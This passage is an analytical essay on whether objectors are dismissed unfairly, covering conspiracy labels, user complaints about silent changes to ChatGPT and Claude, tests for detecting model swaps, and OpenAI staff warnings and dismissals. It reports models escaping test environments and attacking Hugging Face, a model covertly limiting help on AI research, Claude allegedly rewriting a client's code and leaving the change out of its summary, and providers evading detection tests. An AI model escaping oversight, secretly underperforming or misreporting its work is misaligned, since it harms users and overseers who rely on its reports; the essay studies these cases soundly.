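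In an experiment reported in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (Wood, 2016), a similar label, "conspiracy theory", surprisingly had no clear effect on how likely people thought a claim was. Wood asked 150 Americans to rate various claims, calling them "conspiracy theories" for some people and "ideas" for others. On a scale of 1 to 5, speculative claims averaged 2.46 under either name. True claims, such as those about the government's mind-control experiments, averaged 3.34 as conspiracy theories and 3.23 as ideas, a difference that chance could easily explain.

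Because people might already have made up their minds about these subjects, Wood showed 802 others an invented news story about a Canadian election, with either "Conspiracy Theories" or "Corruption Allegations" in the headline. Belief in the accusations averaged 4.81 and 4.89 out of 7 respectively, again with no reliable difference. He had expected the label to reduce belief, and suggests that films have made conspiracies seem romantic or that people now use the phrase for ordinary political scandals. The British Psychological Society's *Labelling something a "conspiracy theory" does little to stop people from believing* describes later experiments that also found no effect. According to PsyPost's *Psychology study explores how labeling an idea a conspiracy theory impacts its* (2022), the psychologist Karen Douglas and her colleagues suspect that people call claims conspiracy theories because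 they already disbelieve them.

These findings count against the idea that a label can discredit a claim by itself. They are weaker evidence about whether a label stops people from checking a claim. Wood did ask participants whether the accusations were worth considering, but they could say yes without having to do anything further. An editor who decides to check a claim has to commit a reporter's time, and may worry about looking foolish. Some labels are also deserved. The NESS (2016), a sceptics' website, defends calling something a pseudoscience when detailed arguments justify the term.

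### Cranks who say they are suppressed

People with baseless theories also complain of suppression, and the complaint is hard to refute because they can always treat a lack of evidence as proof of a good cover-up. Martin comes close to this reasoning in an interview published as *Dissent in Science and Medicine*, where he says he could not have proved that he had been penalised for his own views, and that this helped him realise how much suppression stays invisible. In *How academic orthodoxy is enforced*, a friendly review of one of Martin's books, Myers (1997) says that Martin relies on individual cases because suppression is usually subtle and the people responsible deny it.

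Martin offers three tests: whether the trouble began soon after the person spoke out, whether colleagues with similar records were treated better, and whether other dissenters in the field have suffered too. Timing is weak evidence, because a funder who honestly thought Patterson's 1965 paper was bad would also have dropped him after reading it. A pattern of dissenters suffering isn't conclusive either. Martin cites the damaged careers of scientists who opposed fluoridation and pesticides, but dissenters' careers would also suffer if their work was poor. The comparison with colleagues is the most useful test, but it requires personnel records that outsiders seldom have. The same problem arises with dismissals at OpenAI.

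Documents can settle more if they record conduct that an honest belief that the objector is wrong wouldn't explain. Someone who merely thinks a critic is wrong doesn't need to hide the word "lead" from reporters, demand a veto over a government study, or pass the critic's private notes to the other side. Those letters and contracts make the case against the makers of leaded petrol much stronger than the loss of Patterson's contracts does. The physicists who ignored papers by outsiders did nothing comparable, and the researchers who doubted electromagnetic hypersensitivity kept testing it.

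Even good proof of suppression is only evidence about motive. It doesn't show whether the objector is right about the effect, since a company may also bully a critic who is mistaken. Having powerful enemies doesn't distinguish a sound dissenter from an unsound one either, since some dissenters have powerful supporters. Martin's example is the small minority of scientists who question human-caused climate change with the support of the fossil fuel industry.

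## Were the complainers right? Unannounced changes to AI products

Users of ChatGPT, Claude and similar products have often accused the companies of secretly making the products worse. Such complaints are hard to check because the models run on the companies' own computers. Their output is also partly random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next even if nothing has changed. In five disputes, outsiders eventually learned at least part of what had happened.

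| Dispute | What users said | What the company answered | What had changed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | The model had become "dumber" | OpenAI denied it | A new version behaved differently | OpenAI never accepted a general decline |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Answers had got worse | Anthropic investigated, then agreed | Three bugs | Six weeks from the first bug to a full account |
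| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Another model was answering messages meant for GPT-4o | OpenAI confirmed it | A new safety system | Less than a month |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | The tool had become careless and forgetful | Anthropic denied a secret downgrade, then admitted three mistakes | A setting, a bug and an instruction | Seven weeks from the first change to a full account |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hidden limits amounted to sabotage | Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible | Nothing; the limits were there from release | About a day |

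### GPT-4 in 2023

When users complained about GPT-4, OpenAI denied making significant changes to its models after release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice-president, suggested in July 2023 that people who use a model heavily start to notice faults they had missed.

Days later, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They could compare versions directly because OpenAI still offered developers both the March and June versions of GPT-4. When the researchers asked whether certain numbers were prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

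Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that neither result showed a loss of ability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero. GPT-4 seemed to have switched its default answer from "prime" to "not prime". In the programming test, the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test tried to run the marks along with the code.

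Chen and colleagues then added numbers that weren't prime. The March version scored 84% on the mixed set and the June version scored 51%, about the same as guessing. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when told to. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction still holds, since a model can have an ability that a particular instruction no longer brings out. But users whose instructions had stopped working were still worse off.

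Users were therefore right that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, though OpenAI had announced the June version to developers. Nobody has shown that the model got worse in general, or that OpenAI was trying to save money. In late 2023 users also complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy". OpenAI took the complaint seriously but said it had not updated the model since 11 November and had not intended the behaviour. In January 2024 it released a version meant to reduce the problem.

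Welinder's suggestion has since gained some support. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer, a tie or "both bad". Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej* describes a study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of more than 1.2 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both bad" votes for the same pairs of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. First-time voters were 11.6 points harsher than first-time voters a year earlier, so tiring of the website can't fully explain the rise. The researchers think people had grown used to better models.

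A company may therefore receive more complaints every month about a product it hasn't touched. This adds to the base-rate case for doubting complaints about AI products. But people's standards seem to rise gradually, so this is a poor explanation for a jump in complaints within a few days.

### Claude in August and September 2025

Some users of Claude, Anthropic's model, began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, and complaints jumped on 29 August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) traced the problems to three bugs.

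From 5 August, Anthropic's system mistakenly sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers increased the number of misdirected requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

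On 25 August Anthropic introduced a configuration error that occasionally made very unlikely words likely. Someone writing in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply.

The last bug affected how Claude chooses each word. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, then picks at random among the most likely. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find these. In December 2024 its engineers added a workaround because the most likely word sometimes disappeared from the list. In late August 2025 they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. This exposed a worse fault in the approximate method, which the workaround had been hiding. The fault could appear or disappear depending on details such as how many requests the system was processing together and whether debugging tools were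 turned on.

Anthropic gave several reasons for its slow response. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The engineers also had no clear way to connect complaints with particular changes. When complaints rose on 29 August, they did not at first suspect the change they had made that day.

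The users were right that quality had dropped. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. This is the accused company's own account, and outsiders can't check the records behind it. Still, the symptoms look more like mistakes than attempts to cut costs, since putting Thai into English answers saves no money. The approximate method was meant to save time, but Anthropic had not expected it to affect quality.

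### ChatGPT's safety router in September 2025

People who paid for ChatGPT could choose which model answered them, and some preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5. In September 2025 they noticed that a different model sometimes replied instead. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one of them: "We're getting silent overrides, secret safety routers."

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that switched models for single messages on "sensitive and emotional topics". In the same statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), he said ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. OpenAI had described such switching in a blog post earlier that month as a safeguard for people in acute distress. But according to The Decoder, one user's technical review found that harmless emotional or personal messages also triggered it, as did questions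 about the model's persona.

The users were right about both the effect and its cause. Whether the replies were worse depends on who was asking. A stricter model may be safer for someone in crisis, but an adult who had paid to choose a model could not turn the system off. The stated motive was safety, and nothing in the users' evidence made another motive more likely.

Neither Nield nor The Decoder reports that OpenAI mocked or blamed these objectors, though some users felt patronised by the system itself. They might have been easy to ridicule, because some people had formed emotional attachments to GPT-4o, and OpenAI had withdrawn an update in the spring that flattered users and endorsed destructive feelings. But their claim was unusually easy to check, since anyone could send an emotional message and ask which model had answered. One user documented a switch, and others got similar results.

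### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reads, writes and runs code on a developer's computer. On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, filed a complaint on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. She wrote that Claude Code had been unusable for complex engineering since its February updates.

Laurenzo had analysed 6,852 records of work sessions, containing 234,760 actions by the tool and 17,871 passages of reasoning. According to VentureBeat's summary, she found that from February the model's estimated depth of reasoning fell sharply, and Claude more often stopped early or edited files before doing enough research. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* adds that after early March her software detected Claude giving up, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary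 permission about ten times a day, up from zero.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, thanked her for the analysis on the discussion site Hacker News but disputed her main conclusion. He said one update had only hidden the model's reasoning from view, which also kept it out of the saved records, so her analysis might have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He confirmed that since 9 February the model had decided for itself how long to think, and that since early March Claude Code had used medium effort by default. He said a dialog in the program had told users about the effort change and let them opt out. One reader replied that he hadn't known about it until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that he had lost perhaps a day of work.

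About five hours later, Cherny examined sessions from a user who had already set the effort to high. Posting again as bcherny, he reported that Claude had made things up on turns where it had done no reasoning, and that the automatic setting seemed to be allowing too little reasoning. Readers asked why Laurenzo's complaint was still marked as closed.

On 23 April the company published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which identified three mistakes.

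1. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
2. On 26 March, it tried to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it was doing what it was doing. This also seems to have used up customers' allowances faster. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
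3. On 16 April, it added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. A broader test later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The independent developer Simon Willison concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", although the models themselves did not cause them (Willison, 2026).

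Laurenzo was partly right about the cause. Claude Code did reason less by default from March, and the bug then discarded some of the reasoning Claude had done. But she dated the decline to February, before any of the three mistakes. The hidden reasoning may explain some of her figures, but it can't explain why Claude edited files without reading enough first, because the records still showed those actions. The automatic setting began on 9 February, which fits her date, and Cherny had found it under-performing for one user, but Anthropic doesn't list it among the three mistakes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the company's account does not verify every claim in her report.

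Many users thought that Anthropic was short of computing power and had lowered quality to save it. The company replied that it never intentionally degrades its models. But on 26 March it had announced that customers would use up their five-hour allowances faster at busy times, "to manage growing demand". *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) also reports the company's statement that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Medium effort made customers' allowances last longer, but it also saved Anthropic computing power. The known facts therefore fit either motive, and no internal document has emerged to show which one Anthropic had.

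Some of the most popular evidence was poor. On 12 April the company BridgeMind posted that Claude Opus 4.6 had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% on its benchmark, which it took as proof of a downgrade. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first run had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks the runs shared, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance. If Anthropic's dates are right, BridgeMind also posted its result between the second fix and the third mistake. Another viral post claimed that someone had measured Claude getting 67% "dumber". That figure apparently came from Laurenzo's estimate of how much less the model was thinking, not from a measure of how capable it was.

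Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit", meaning that the company had made them doubt their own judgement. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent. It had a reasonable defence for the effort setting, because it had disclosed the change in a dialog and a public list of changes. However, Nolan adds that people using Claude's desktop version could not change the setting. The forgetting bug was hidden from everyone, including Anthropic.

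### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. One paragraph of the 319-page card disclosed that Fable would deliberately give weaker help with some work on the most advanced AI models, such as building the systems that train them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that users would see a notice when a less powerful model took over a request about cybersecurity or biology. The limit on AI research, however, was "not visible to the user". Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

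Anthropic's terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that a technical limit would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". It was also concerned that other developers might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. One practical argument for keeping such a limit invisible is that people trying to evade it would know from a visible refusal when to reword their requests. But a researcher whose harmless request triggers an invisible limit can't report the mistake, because she doesn't know about it.

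Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, immediately called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the view that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Within about a day, Anthropic decided to make the limits visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It warned that more harmless requests might trigger the limits while it refined the system.

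The critics Goldman quotes didn't have to prove the effect or its cause, because they were objecting to a policy Anthropic had written down, not reporting weak answers they had received. If Anthropic hadn't disclosed the policy, a researcher who got poor advice from Fable would probably have assumed the model was bad at the task. Anthropic had also admitted it meant to limit the model, so the dispute over motive was about whether it wanted safety or an advantage over competitors. A rule against helping competitors could serve both purposes, and it's unclear from the reversal which mattered more.

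### Two cases from autumn 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI changed the model behind the free version of ChatGPT to give shorter and less flattering answers. In its accompanying report, OpenAI acknowledged that the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of the company's measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, but it gave figures for its tests on health questions. In those tests, the average answer became about 12% shorter and the main score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. Users who know about the report can cite it when they complain that this version is less accurate.

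A dispute about Claude that autumn was much less clear. Jake Kozloski, the head of a matchmaking company called Keeper, said that Claude had secretly rewritten some of the company's code to ignore members' preferences about skin tone. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that he published a code change that Claude had co-written, and claimed that it affected about 6.5% of members. He also accused Claude of sabotaging a model that estimated IQ, but had not released the logs for that claim.

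Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that Claude could become too attached to rules it had set itself during long tasks, and that the company had not trained it to sabotage work. Kozloski had good evidence that the code had changed. His best evidence for sabotage, which is a claim about motive, was that a summary Claude wrote for Keeper's managers left out the rule on skin tone. That could be an attempt to hide the rule or a badly written summary. Keeper could at least inspect the code, whereas customers can't inspect the model.

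### Testing for a silent change

Outsiders can sometimes detect a change in a model without inspecting it. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, proposes a way to test whether two sets of answers are likely to have come from the same model.

1. The tester sends a fixed set of questions, several times each, to a version she trusts. For a model that anyone can download, this can be a copy on her own computer.
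2. She sends the same questions to the service she suspects.
3. She measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets. If the sets come from the same model, answers should be about as similar between sets as within them.
4. She shuffles all the answers into two random piles, repeats the measurement, and does this many times. If the real sets differ more than nearly all the random piles do, the two versions are probably different.

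For example, suppose a trusted version answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the suspect version answers "yes" 50% of the time. Two answers from the trusted version match with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Two answers from the suspect version match 50% of the time, as does one answer from each version. The measure of difference is 0.58 + 0.50 − (2 × 0.50), or 0.08. It would be zero if the versions were identical.

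With about ten answers to each question, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. Eleven services gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's own version.

Users of Claude and ChatGPT can't download a trusted copy, so they would need to have saved enough answers before the change. Few people do this before they have a reason to complain. The test also shows only that something is different, not whether the answers have got worse, and a harmless technical adjustment could trigger it.

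A change is much harder to detect when it affects only some requests. If a fraction *s* of requests go to a different model, the measure of difference shrinks to *s*² of its full size, and the tester needs roughly 1/*s*² times as many answers. For Anthropic's routing bug in 2025, she would have needed about 39 times as many answers in the worst hour, when *s* was 0.16, and more than 15,000 times as many in early August, when it was 0.008. She would also have needed to spread her requests across many accounts or sessions, because the system tended to keep each user on the same server.

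She also has to test the right thing. According to Anthropic, the three mistakes in 2026 affected Claude Code and related products but not the API, which other companies' programs use to reach the model. A test of the API would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were having problems. With Fable, questions about training AI models would have triggered the limit, but questions about cooking would not. Even if she had asked the right questions, she would have had no unrestricted version to compare with, because the limit had been there since release.

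Will Cai and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests based only on a model's text are unreliable if a dishonest provider swaps models at random, or recognises the test questions and sends them to the genuine model. Volkswagen's software also cheated by recognising when a car was being tested in a laboratory. The probabilities that a model assigns to each word are better evidence, but many companies don't release them. Special hardware can certify which program is running, but only if the provider agrees to use it.

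A user may need a very large test to show that quality has fallen, and not only that answers have changed. Suppose a tool's success rate drops from 70% to 67%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance, she would have to try about 3,750 tasks on each version. Detecting a drop from 70% to 50% would take only about 90 tasks on each version.

### Evidence, standing and numbers

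Anthropic investigated in 2025 because reports had become too frequent and persistent to ignore. The volume of reports was less useful for finding the cause, since many people were repeating the same few claims, such as BridgeMind's. Anthropic credited users who sent reports through the program, or who posted specific examples its engineers could reproduce, with identifying the 2026 faults. These disputes therefore support the argument for pooling evidence, as long as people pool their own observations and not each other's conclusions.

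A complainer's professional standing mostly affected how much attention the complaint got. Laurenzo filed hers under a username, but readers soon connected it with her job, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, whose headline leads with her position. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reported more than 2,200 reactions and 293 comments within days. Her position did not make Anthropic accept her conclusion. Good records also got an answer for seanGSISG, a pseudonymous user who presented data on nearly 120,000 requests to show that Claude Code had started to store some material for five minutes instead of an hour. Anthropic confirmed that it had made a change on 6 March but denied that this was a downgrade.

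The view that secrecy deprives objectors of proof best explains these cases. In every dispute over a fall in quality, users noticed a problem before they could establish its cause. Outsiders could test GPT-4 for changes because OpenAI had kept the old version available, but Claude's users had to wait for Anthropic to explain. Critics of Fable succeeded within a day because they had the policy in writing, though their unusual prominence may partly explain their success.

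There is little sign that either company set out to discredit objectors. Closing a complaint and telling people to change a setting is irritating, but an engineer who thought the setting was the problem would do the same. Organisational blindness is a better explanation, at least for Claude Code. Anthropic's tests were too narrow to show the decline, and some of its staff were using a different version of the program from the one customers had.

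## Does inside knowledge help? Warnings from staff of AI companies

An employee who warns about her own company has advantages over its customers. She may have read the logs and run the tests, and the company judged her competent enough to hire. If people dismiss objectors mainly for lacking records or standing, employees should do much better than outsiders. OpenAI's disputes with its staff are a useful test because so many have become public. Its executives seem to have understood the warnings and said they agreed with some, but that did not always change what the company did.

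### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

Few insiders have had better standing than the board members who dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. One of them, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had listed 20 occasions when he believed Altman had misled executives, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. But 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, and he soon returned. An investigation later concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to share information with the investigators, who may therefore have missed things that employees knew.

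By May 2024, eight people known for their concern about safety had left OpenAI. At least four of them appear not to have signed the letter supporting Altman. Jan Leike, who resigned, had helped lead a team working on how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said the team was "struggling for compute". OpenAI fired two others who worked on the team's research, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking.

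Another of the eight, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up shares in OpenAI so that he could criticise it freely. The company's standard leaving papers had included a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to speak ill of it. In May 2024 OpenAI said it would remove the clause and release former employees from it, except where both sides had made the promise. Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024) reports that a spokesperson apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back shares from people who refused to sign. But such a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. While the clause was in force, outsiders who heard no complaints from former staff couldn't tell whether they were satisfied or had promised to keep quiet.

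The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up such clauses, set up anonymous channels for raising concerns, and not retaliate against people who go public after those channels fail.

### Two emails about testing

In 2026 two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no security measures. Some months later, models broke out of their testing environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The New York Times revealed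 the emails on 29 September in an article reprinted by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

OpenAI's side of this story is poorly documented. According to an AI-generated summary printed above The Straits Times' article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), OpenAI claims to be committed to safety and to act promptly on reported problems.

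The reporters saw the messages, which is good evidence that the exchange took place. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. The headline is slightly unfair to the executives, because they did answer. They seem to have accepted that the worry was real but put the release date first. This resembles the deaf effect in software projects.

The warning also fits what happened unusually well. The employees had said nobody was watching the tests closely enough, and the models then escaped from tests. The monitoring they wanted might not have stopped the attack, however. As with the Boeing engineers' emails, reporters also had a reason to pick out the one warning that came before a disaster.

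Independent security researchers fared no better, even with proof. They told the Times that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports of flaws that had let them read employees' internal messages.

### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had let two outside groups examine its records of the attack: METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research.

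OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also told the American broadcaster NPR that each of them had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

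The researchers described more specific accusations.

| Researcher | Why OpenAI fired them, by their own account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was METR's technical contact, so talking to it was his job |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access |

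In a joint letter, the fired OpenAI safety researchers said they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (the top executives). They also said that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being the source of a news article about new OpenAI models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor.

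These accounts are closer than they sound. Someone whose job is to give information to outside investigators constantly has to judge how much to share, so Korbak could honestly believe he had stayed within the rules while his managers honestly believed he had not. Wang's account also fits OpenAI's statement that the matter went beyond dealings with an evaluator, since the email she describes did not involve METR. But OpenAI did not tell the public what each of them had done or when. An employer can have good legal reasons to keep such details private, but those reasons would hardly apply to the employee himself. Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing.

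Brian Martin's three tests for suppression don't settle the question. The dismissals came soon after METR published its report in August, which would fit either retaliation or an investigation into how the researchers had handled information. OpenAI had also fired safety researchers in 2024 for alleged leaks, but safety staff deal with outside groups more than most employees do, so they might get into more confidentiality disputes even if the company applied its rules fairly. Only OpenAI has the records that would show how it treated other employees accused of similar breaches.

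The dispute is almost entirely about conduct and motive. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors in, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety staff talk openly with others in the field. OpenAI had already decided that it could no longer trust the researchers, but an unnamed research leader there wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their advice, and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." But Wang thought the remaining employees would conclude that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

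### Access to OpenAI's staff

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but on 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and the argument moved to whether they had received it.

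METR will study how models misbehaved during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They may speak to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

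Apollo's publication terms matter just as much to a worried employee. Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These terms protect OpenAI against rumours and honest mistakes, but they also make it hard for an employee who saw a problem and kept no document to get it into a report.

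OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but agreed that it fell short of Altman's promise, as did all three dismissed researchers. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

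California sued OpenAI the week of the announcement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. If the case goes forward, the state may be able to obtain emails that assessors and journalists cannot.

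### A survey about silence

The employees who emailed executives or posted letters may be unusual. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. For 54%, this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% said they feared losing company shares.

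A firm called Movchan Agency carried out the survey and published it on its own blog. We can't conclude much from it about AI companies in general until we know how many people Movchan asked, how it found them, and which jobs it counted as AI work. An online poll that attracted people with grievances could easily produce a figure like this.

The survey question is also broader than the headline. An engineer who let a colleague's optimistic accuracy figure pass without comment would count, even if nobody's safety was at stake. The question also seems to cover a person's whole time at work, which makes a high figure less surprising. Suppose everyone has attended 100 meetings, with an independent 1.7% chance of staying silent about a concern in each. The chance of never having stayed silent is 0.983^100, or 18%, so 82% of people would say that they had. About 51% would have done it more than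 once, which is close to what Movchan found. The survey is therefore compatible with a workplace where people nearly always speak up.

Even then, the silences could do harm, since one meeting in 59 might be the one that mattered. But the figure doesn't show that four in five AI workers are hiding something dangerous. The reasons people gave are more useful, because they match the pressures that OpenAI's staff described in 2024, when those who left and criticised the company risked losing their shares.

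### People called "doomers"

Employees who speak up may be called "doomers", a word for people who expect advanced AI to end in disaster, possibly in human extinction. Some people use the word neutrally, while others use it to suggest that the fear comes from the speaker's temperament. The word covers a wide range of opinion. Researchers also disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, considers it effectively zero.

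One argument against the "doomers" is that most experts are less worried. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, which suggested that most are not concerned about an existential threat, and contrasts their views with the headlines that "doomers" attract. The survey is a good reason not to present the fear as the field's consensus. It is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because a researcher could think there was a 2% chance of catastrophe, spend no time worrying about it, and still agree that someone should check.

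Other critics object to who funds the warnings. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its donors prioritise AI risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the organisation behind one widely cited survey had received money from such donors, and that some researchers thought this might have influenced how it asked about existential risk. It is better to judge the survey by the wording of its questions, since a biased funder can still pay for a fair survey. The same caution applies to people who play down the risk while working for companies that sell AI.

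The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt says some people in AI also think the focus on extinction takes attention away from other issues. They could be right even if the extinction risk is real, because their argument is about how to divide limited attention.

People with these fears have sometimes had influence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that this helped people who shared the concern find jobs in AI companies, universities and government. The effort had much less success with the public. In research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, the public ranked existential risk lowest among its potential concerns about AI. So by April 2026, campaigners were turning to people who make social media videos.

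The Hugging Face attack drew more attention to these fears. That July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for this idea. An Anthropic researcher then resigned with dire warnings that reached lawmakers, and some company executives said they also favoured slowing down. After that, it was harder to claim that only outsiders who didn't understand the technology were concerned. But the signatures, like users' complaints, may not have been independent evidence, because many signers could have been reacting to the same few alarming reports.

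### A warning and a forecast

The attack was much stronger evidence for the two employees' warning than for the general forecast that AI will end in catastrophe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that OpenAI monitors its tests badly. She also thinks a breakout within a few months is 20% likely if the monitoring is bad and 2% likely if it is good. When a breakout happens, she should raise her estimate that the monitoring is bad from 30% to 81%.

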